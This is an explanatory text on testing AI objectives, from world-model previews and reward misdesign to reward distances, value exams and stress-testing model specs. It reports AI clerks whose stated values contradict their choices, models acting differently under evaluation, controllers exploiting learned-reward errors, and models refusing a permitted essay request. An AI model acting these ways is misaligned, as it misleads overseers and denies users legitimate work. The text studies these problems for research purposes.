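Suppose the lake model predicts one day at a time and is right about each day with probability 0.98. If its errors are independent, the probability that it is right for 50 days in a row is

$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36.$$

From 1 January to 1 July is 181 daily steps, and the probability that the model is right on all of them falls to about 0.03. To raise that probability to 90%, the model would have to be right on each day with probability 0.9994. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors judged clips that were also 50 steps long, but each clip covered less than a second of play.

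However, an error in the prediction for one day in March needn't make the prediction for July wrong. If treatment halves the bacteria count every night, it also halves any error in the count, so an error of 40 shrinks to 0.04 after ten nights. The July prediction is less reliable if a small error can change what happens next, for example if the model wrongly predicts a count just below the level at which the controller closes the beach.

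Errors also depend on what the system does. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that when a policy trains inside a video model, errors build up along the trajectories the policy chooses, and that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits. Similarly, the lake model has plenty of data on ordinary doses but less on the unusual plans for which people most need a preview.

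Researchers have several ways to reduce this drift. Rahtz and colleagues trained their simulator on predictions many steps ahead, which kept long clips coherent. *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (2026) describes a newer technique, Self Forcing, which trains a video model on histories the model itself generated, giving it practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

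Rahtz and colleagues' agent also planned only 100 steps ahead, carried out the first 50, and then planned again from what it actually saw. Replanning would help the lake controller in June, but not the manager, who has to judge the whole prediction in January.

### What the preview leaves out

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* raises a different objection, using the example of an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them for a ranking. One of these worlds contains a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. Unless the system already treats the genocide as important enough to show, people won't notice it and will rank that world as highly as one without it. If some of the pictures, probably from news reports, do show mass graves, people will rank those worlds low, but the system may learn only that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

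The system could describe its possible actions instead and ask people to rank those. Wentworth replies that people can't work out all the consequences, may predict them wrongly, and may lack the concepts to understand the action, as someone from before modern science would with genetic engineering. If the lake's system told the manager how many kilograms of disinfectant it planned to use each week, she probably couldn't tell that the fish would die.

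Judging by snapshots is already common in machine learning. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), a model that can interpret images compares two pieces of robot behaviour using the first, middle and last frames of each. The researchers found this a good compromise for their tasks. But if the robot dropped a cup and picked it up again between two of these frames, they would not show the drop.

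Choosing queries by disagreement helps with this if at least one candidate objective includes the missing thing. If one candidate penalises dead fish and another doesn't, the program may show the manager two lakes that differ only in their fish. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, dropping the disagreement queries hurt performance on the digits and the map, while in car racing the queries for unsafe behaviour mattered most. EARS relies on disagreement alone, and with true preferences it needed no more judgements than methods that used real trajectories. As with TiCoder, though, the program won't generate queries about anything that all the candidates leave out.

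The manager could also explore the predicted July herself, the way DROPJ's users drive around in the simulator. She might look along the far shore or under the water, but what she saw would depend on the model's training data. A video model trained on ordinary lakes might well show healthy fish because ordinary lakes have them.

An AI assistant could point out things the reviewer has missed. Reddy and colleagues and Rahtz and colleagues both suggest such help for outcomes that people can't judge alone. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in code. People working with it wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent faults than the model did by itself. But a code reviewer has the whole program in front of her and can check each complaint. The manager could check a complaint about dead fish only against the same world model, or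 by asking a biologist.

### Choosing from a million plans

Even a very good reviewer can approve mostly bad plans if the system searches through enough of them. Suppose the system considers a million plans, of which 10 are good, and the reviewer approves every good plan but also 1 in 1,000 of the bad ones. She then approves 10 good plans and about 1,000 bad ones, so an approved plan has only about a 1% chance of being good. For that chance to be at least 50%, she would have to approve no more than 1 bad plan in 100,000.

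Adding a second reviewer with the same error rate would leave only about one bad plan if the two made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes would probably overlap, though, because both would be watching the same misleading predictions. If the system searches for plans that reviewers approve, the error rate measured on ordinary plans will also underestimate how often reviewers are wrong about the plans it finds.

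Having people judge a million clips is impractical. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors took about 90 seconds per clip, and at that rate a million clips would take about 25,000 hours. In one robotics project that *No Free Checker* describes, people rate some of the videos and a model learns to rate the rest. *Physical AI* warns that automatic scoring adds its own errors, and may count a failure as a success even when the world model predicted the failure correctly.

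Ranking plans by predicted score has a similar problem. Suppose every plan would give 20 open days at the beach, but the predictions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 days. On average, the highest prediction will be about 28 days among 10 plans, 36 among 1,000, and 44 among a million. Every plan would still give 20 days, so the higher predictions come entirely from larger errors.

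*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports this pattern in a strategy game with seven players. An agent considered several possible moves, and a language model predicted the board after each. When the model had no information about what the other players would do, the predicted gain grew as the agent compared more moves, but the real gain did not.

Limiting the search helps if the smaller set contains a higher proportion of good plans, for example because the system stays close to what experienced operators do. With 10 good plans among 100, the reviewer would have less than a one in ten chance of approving a bad one. Reducing the number of plans isn't enough by itself. If the system draws 1,000 plans at random from the same million, the expected proportion of good plans is unchanged, so the reviewer will approve about one bad plan and will probably never see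 a good one.

ReQueST's preference for realistic trajectories is a limit of this kind, and it worked best in car racing, where viewers could make little sense of unrealistic clips. But a summer in which the lake has a reading of 3 and no fish would be unlike any on record, so the same limit could keep that outcome out of the preview. The deployed controller therefore needs the same limit. If the engineer shows the manager the best of 128 plans and the controller later chooses from a million, the controller may well find a plan that no reviewer has seen and that the objective badly overrates.

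Some recent systems instead collect real outcomes where their predictions are likely to be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to predict how well research proposals will turn out, carries out a few of the highest-rated ones, and adds the results to the records the model uses for its predictions. The lake's engineer can't observe July's outcome in January, but he could test the dose from the best-looking plan in a tank of lake water with a few fish.

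## Testing reward models and written instructions before use

Trying a dose in a tank of lake water tests one plan. The engineer can also test the objective that selected the plan, if it already exists as a reward function, a trained scoring model or a written document. He collects cases where he trusts somebody's judgement, then checks whether the objective leads to the same verdicts. Some published objectives fail this test on very easy cases.

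### Rewards that favour a crash over a parked car

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and studied 10 of them closely. They compared the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could work out both totals for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the drive that ended in a crash scored higher.

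A designer can easily write a reward function that mistakenly scores a crash above staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres of progress and loses 10 points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 50 − 10 = 40 points, while staying parked earns 0.

A reward function can pass this test and still tolerate far too much risk. If a completed trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, then driving beats staying parked whenever the chance $p$ of completing the trip satisfies

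$$10p-50(1-p)>0,$$

which means $p>5/6$. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one trip in seven should be on the road. Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the nine published functions. None of them required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The most cautious one would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

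A researcher might reply that a realistic penalty for crashes would teach a system that is still learning to drive to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The true reward function stays fixed, and the smaller penalty is only a temporary training aid.

They propose eight checks altogether. Another is for rewards that encourage a way of driving instead of measuring its results, which they found in 13 of the 19 publications. One paper's reward function penalised changing lanes, for example, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Others are for loopholes, missing or redundant considerations, and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

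The last check is whether the designers chose the reward by trial and error, adjusting it until the trained agent behaved well. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done this, which may explain why the bad rewards went unnoticed. A reward tuned this way can work with one learning algorithm and one length of training, but its effect with others is unknown.

### Scoring a reward against an expert's ranking

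Comparing two drives shows only whether a reward function is wrong about that pair. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure of how often it is wrong, the trajectory alignment coefficient. An expert ranks some trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and a program ranks the same ones by their expected total reward. If $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ the number that they put in opposite orders, the coefficient is

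$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $X_0$ counts the pairs tied only under the reward function and $Y_0$ those tied only for the expert. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Their example uses the earlier scores of 10, 0 and −50 and adds a gamble, a car that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10%. The gamble's average score is 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, whereas a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, even though the one pair the reward function gets wrong decides whether a dangerous car goes out on the road.

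Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for a small game about finding food and water. They could all see a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They chose the function that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. But the "expert" ranking came from the game's own scoring rule, so it was guaranteed to be correct. A real expert could rank the trajectories wrongly, which would make a high coefficient misleading.

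In a harder study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time one of the researchers had judged pairs of video clips by eye. Agents trained on the rewards of the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. The work was also slow, and even people who saw the coefficient adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

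The result also depends on which trajectories the expert ranks. In the food-and-water game, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200. But Muslimani and colleagues had chosen trajectories with varied behaviour, and they warn that if all the trajectories come from one region, faults elsewhere can go unnoticed.

### Different numbers, same ranking

If the engineer has two candidate reward functions, he can try comparing them directly, but comparing their numbers is misleading. Suppose the lake is either dirty or clean each day, and a reward one day later counts half as much. Function A simply pays 1 for every day that ends with a clean lake. Function B looks perverse, since it gives −2 for keeping a clean lake clean:

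| Change over the day | A | B | A adjusted | B adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirty to dirty | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| dirty to clean | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| clean to dirty | 0 | −7 | −0.5 | −1 |
| clean to clean | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Yet A and B rank all policies in the same order. Starting from a dirty lake, a system that cleans it on the first day and keeps it clean for ever earns $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$ under A and $4-2(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots)=2$ under B. A system that leaves it dirty earns 0 under A and −2 under B. From this start, any policy's total under B is twice its total under A, minus 2, because B is A doubled plus a harmless bonus of the kind that Ng and colleagues described.

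The last two columns come from a method called EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed to remove such differences. It replaces each reward by

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount (here ½) and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. This cancels any bonus of Ng's kind. B's adjusted rewards are then exactly twice A's. EPIC finally computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted functions, which ignores scale, and turns it into a distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ between 0 and 1. For A and B the correlation is 1, so the distance is 0. A measure that can assign zero distance to functions with different numbers is called a pseudometric, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives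 this property as the reason for using one.

EPIC can be unreliable for learned rewards because it averages over randomly combined states and actions, including steps that may be impossible in practice, such as a filthy lake turning clean in a minute. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that such steps lie outside the training data, where the learned values are inaccurate.

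*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distance measures that also take into account how the environment behaves. If a treatment cleans the lake half the time, a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure averages the same as a reward of 1 either way, so STARC measures treat the two rewards as equal. They assign zero distance to two reward functions exactly when the functions rank all policies the same way.

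They also limit how much harm a wrong reward can do. Let $R_1$ be the true reward and $R_2$ the one the system uses, and let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average totals that policy $\pi$ earns under each. Suppose the system switches from $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that scores at least as well under $R_2$. Then the regret, the amount lost by the true standard, satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

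where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. With an invented $U$ of 5 and a distance of 0.02, the switch could cost at most 10% of the gap between the best and the worst possible policy. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch really would be costly. EPIC gives neither bound in this form. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC measure had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

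In a continuous environment, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimate can be poor. When Skalse and colleagues added a harmless bonus to the reward for a robot arm, the estimated distance was about 0.9 when it should have been 0. It was still smaller than the distances for three rewards that really were different.

Both methods only measure the distance between two reward functions. To find out how far her objective is from what she wants, the manager would need a reward function that captures what she wants, and if she had one, she would give it to the system. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained in different ways and looking for clusters, because a result that several training methods produce is more likely to be right. This is reasonable if the training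 methods lead to different errors, but three models trained on summers in which the fish were alive may all be wrong about dead fish.

### A short exam for values

A person who can answer questions about what she wants may not need to write a reward function. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues ask when a short exam, like a driving test, can certify that an agent's values agree with a person's. They count the agent as aligned if no other policy scores higher than the agent's under the person's reward function.

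A short exam can work if the agent's and the person's reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. Suppose the features are open days at the beach and dead fish. If an agent that values open days prefers 20 open days with no dead fish to 30 open days with 150 dead fish, then preventing one fish death is worth more to it than a fifteenth of an open day. The agent would therefore also refuse to kill 40 fish for 2 more open days, so the exam doesn't need to include that question. Each answer rules out all the weights that conflict with it, and the exam is long enough when every remaining set of weights leads only to policies the person would consider best.

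In one small grid world, the agent should reach a green square and stay out of blue water. Two questions were enough to test an agent on this. One checks whether the agent prefers finishing on green to wandering over more white squares, and the other whether it prefers white squares to blue ones. In a driving simulation where the person was also simulated, one six-question exam classified every test agent correctly. When Brown and colleagues used preferences from real people in a pilot study, accuracy was 72%.

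The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent must be rational, meaning that it always does what is best by its own reward function, and its answers must reflect that function. Baines and colleagues' AI clerks, which claimed to prefer rules to profit and then picked the cheap crew, would do well in such an interview even though their answers didn't match their choices. If the examiner can only watch what the agent does in chosen situations, exact certification is impossible, because the agent might act differently the next time. The person's and the agent's reward functions must also use the same features, because an exam about open days and bacteria can't reveal that an agent doesn't care about fish.

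Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can suffice for an infinite family of environments, at least approximately. But each "question" means building a special test environment and asking for the agent's complete policy in it, which the town could not do.

### A rare outcome with the wrong score

Most learned rewards have no proof like Brown and colleagues'. Engineers usually check the reward model on data held back from training, but as Skalse and colleagues point out, maximising the reward leads a system to cases unlike the ones in that data.

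High accuracy on the kept-back data can go with a terrible result. Suppose a reward model for the lake has learned from past and simulated summers, with these invented scores:

| Outcome on 1 July | Share of the data | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty water | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Clean water, live fish | 59.99% | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor reads 3, dead fish | 0.01% | −10 | 1.1 |

The average error is $0.0001\times 11.1\approx 0.0011$. If the engineer draws pairs of different outcomes from the same data, the reward model puts them in the right order 99.96% of the time. These results make the model look very accurate. But a controller that can bring about any of the three outcomes will choose the dead fish, because the model gives it the highest score, 1.1. The true value of that outcome is −10, the worst of the three, and the controller could have had 1.

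A smaller average error doesn't necessarily help. If the third outcome were ten times rarer, the average error would be ten times smaller, and the controller would still kill the fish. So for any average error above zero, there is a set of data on which the reward model has that average error and still leads to the worst outcome.

Low error does give a guarantee if the data cover every outcome well enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error and $q$ the rarest outcome's share of the data. No single score can be off by more than $\varepsilon/q$, so choosing the outcome with the highest learned score loses at most $2\varepsilon/q$ in true score compared with the best outcome. In this example the limit is about 22, which is useless because the true scores span only 11. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, the engineer would need an average error below 0.00005. If an outcome never appears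 in the data, $q$ is zero and there is no guarantee.

Distances between rewards have the same problem. With the table's weights of 40%, 59.99% and 0.01%, the EPIC distance between the true and learned scores is only 0.11, but it rises to 0.87 if all three outcomes count equally. Gleave and colleagues' bound on regret contains a factor $K$ for how much more often a policy visits a situation than that situation appears in the comparison data. Here $K$ would have to be at least 10,000.

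Real training does not usually reach the worst case immediately. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which increasing optimisation of a learned reward first improved the results, as measured by a trusted standard, and then made them worse. An engineer who stopped checking early would have seen only the improvement.

### What benchmark scores predict

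Public benchmarks for language-model reward models present answers of known quality and measure how often the reward model scores the better one higher. Developers can then train a language model on the reward model's scores, often with the PPO algorithm, or use best-of-N, in which the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one.

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, was a poor predictor of training results by late 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. Researchers have designed newer benchmarks to predict these results better.

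*RewardBench 2* (2025) gives results for nine strong "on-policy" reward models, roughly those built from the same model as the system they train. Their benchmark scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but after PPO training the resulting systems all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The system trained with the highest-scoring reward model got 59.8, and the one trained with the lowest-scoring got 60.2. Across the nine, the rank correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.3, but with differences this small it may be mostly noise, so the negative sign means little. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for best-of-N, where the reward model picks the best of a few answers. The benchmark is more useful there, which makes sense because that task is much closer to what it tests. Because all nine reward models are strong, the comparison also can't show how well the benchmark identifies bad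 ones.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models fit the preferences of individual users. Its rank correlation with later results is 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older test sets. Its scores are much higher, above 0.9 out of 1, on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. A developer could reasonably use it to shortlist reward models, but would still have to train a system with each shortlisted model and have people judge the answers.

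The people who write benchmarks also make mistakes, as the audits of coding benchmarks showed. But even a benchmark with perfect labels couldn't test how an objective will score the new answers that training produces, because the benchmark's answers existed before training began.

### Stress-testing a behaviour document

A document such as OpenAI's Model Spec has no numbers to compare, so a tester has to find out what it requires in particular cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where good principles conflict.

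They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that is hard to answer while respecting both values. It then wrote two more versions from users who already leaned toward one of the values. In one request, someone who has to face the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph saying, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. The method produced more than 410,000 requests.

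Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a rubric of possible answers, from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and then matched each model's answer to a point on that scale. Asking only for a number would often have given unreliable scores. The disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divides them more. For example, if five models score 1, 1, 4, 5 and 5 on that value, the disagreement is about 1.8. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, and more than 70,000 requests showed this kind of split among most of the models.

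Disagreement across companies may only reflect different rules, so the more informative test used the five OpenAI models, which share one document, the Model Spec. Three language models judged whether each answer complied with it. They found that all five models failed on 0.7% of requests where the five hardly disagreed, and on 9.7% where they disagreed most. When five quite different answers all break the rules, it may be that no answer could have followed them.

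Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found contradictions in the Model Spec. Its principles included assuming that users have good intentions and avoiding dangerous help. Given a request with both a legitimate research use and a harmful one, a model broke the first principle by refusing and the second by helping. The list of forbidden content did not mention the particular risk.

They also found gaps. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain homemade guns, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer, so the document gave no reason to prefer the refusals that offered alternatives.

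The judges often disagreed about what the text meant. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 68 to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge passed the answer because nothing in it was false, while another failed it because leaving out well-established science is not factual. Once someone had pointed out this disagreement, whoever wrote the accuracy rule could settle it with one sentence.

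These results cover the 2025 text and that year's models, and language models assigned the label "all five failed". Some of those failures may come from the models rather than the document. The method still looks very good for finding passages that need rewriting, because it is cheap to run and a person can read the cases it flags.

A model trained on a document that passes such a test may still not follow it. In Baines and colleagues' 2026 experiment with the Charter, a few contrary examples were enough to cause this. A developer who tests a constitution by watching the model may also be seeing how it behaves in tests rather than in ordinary use. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on texts that describe evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

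### When all the models agree

A passage may still have problems even if every model reads it the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers think this broke the Model Spec, which told models to present views from across the range of opinion and gave a similar example in which the model should help a tobacco company with a business plan. That reading can be disputed, since the document also asked for factual accuracy. But the models' agreement doesn't settle the dispute, because they could all have learned the same habit of refusing.

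Language models learn from much the same text and often from one another's outputs, so they tend to share the ordinary reading of a sentence. An author's mistake is often that the ordinary reading isn't what she meant. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a sentence, read in the ordinary way, says what its author intended. If it does, the models agree on it 90% of the time. If it doesn't, they still agree 80% of the time, because the sentence is nearly as clear either way. After seeing them agree, the chance that the sentence is right becomes

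$$\frac{0.8\times0.9}{0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.8}\approx0.82,$$

which is hardly more than before. Disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.67. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is typical. A split among the models often reveals an unclear sentence, while agreement can't distinguish a sentence that is clear and right from one that is clear and wrong.

Suppose a lake's manager writes, "Tell the public promptly about any problem with the water." Twelve models might all take this to mean posting a notice the same day. But she meant as soon as the health officer confirms the problem, because a false alarm last August emptied the campsite. Only she knows what she meant, so she has to compare the models' answers with her own.

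The manager's own answers are more useful if she writes them down before reading any others. Großmann argues that people should judge alignment against a target fixed in advance, because an intention reconstructed afterwards can make almost any bad outcome count as "unintended". It can also make an answer seem intended when it wasn't. If the manager first reads twelve fluent answers that all recommend a same-day notice, she may decide that she had meant this all along.
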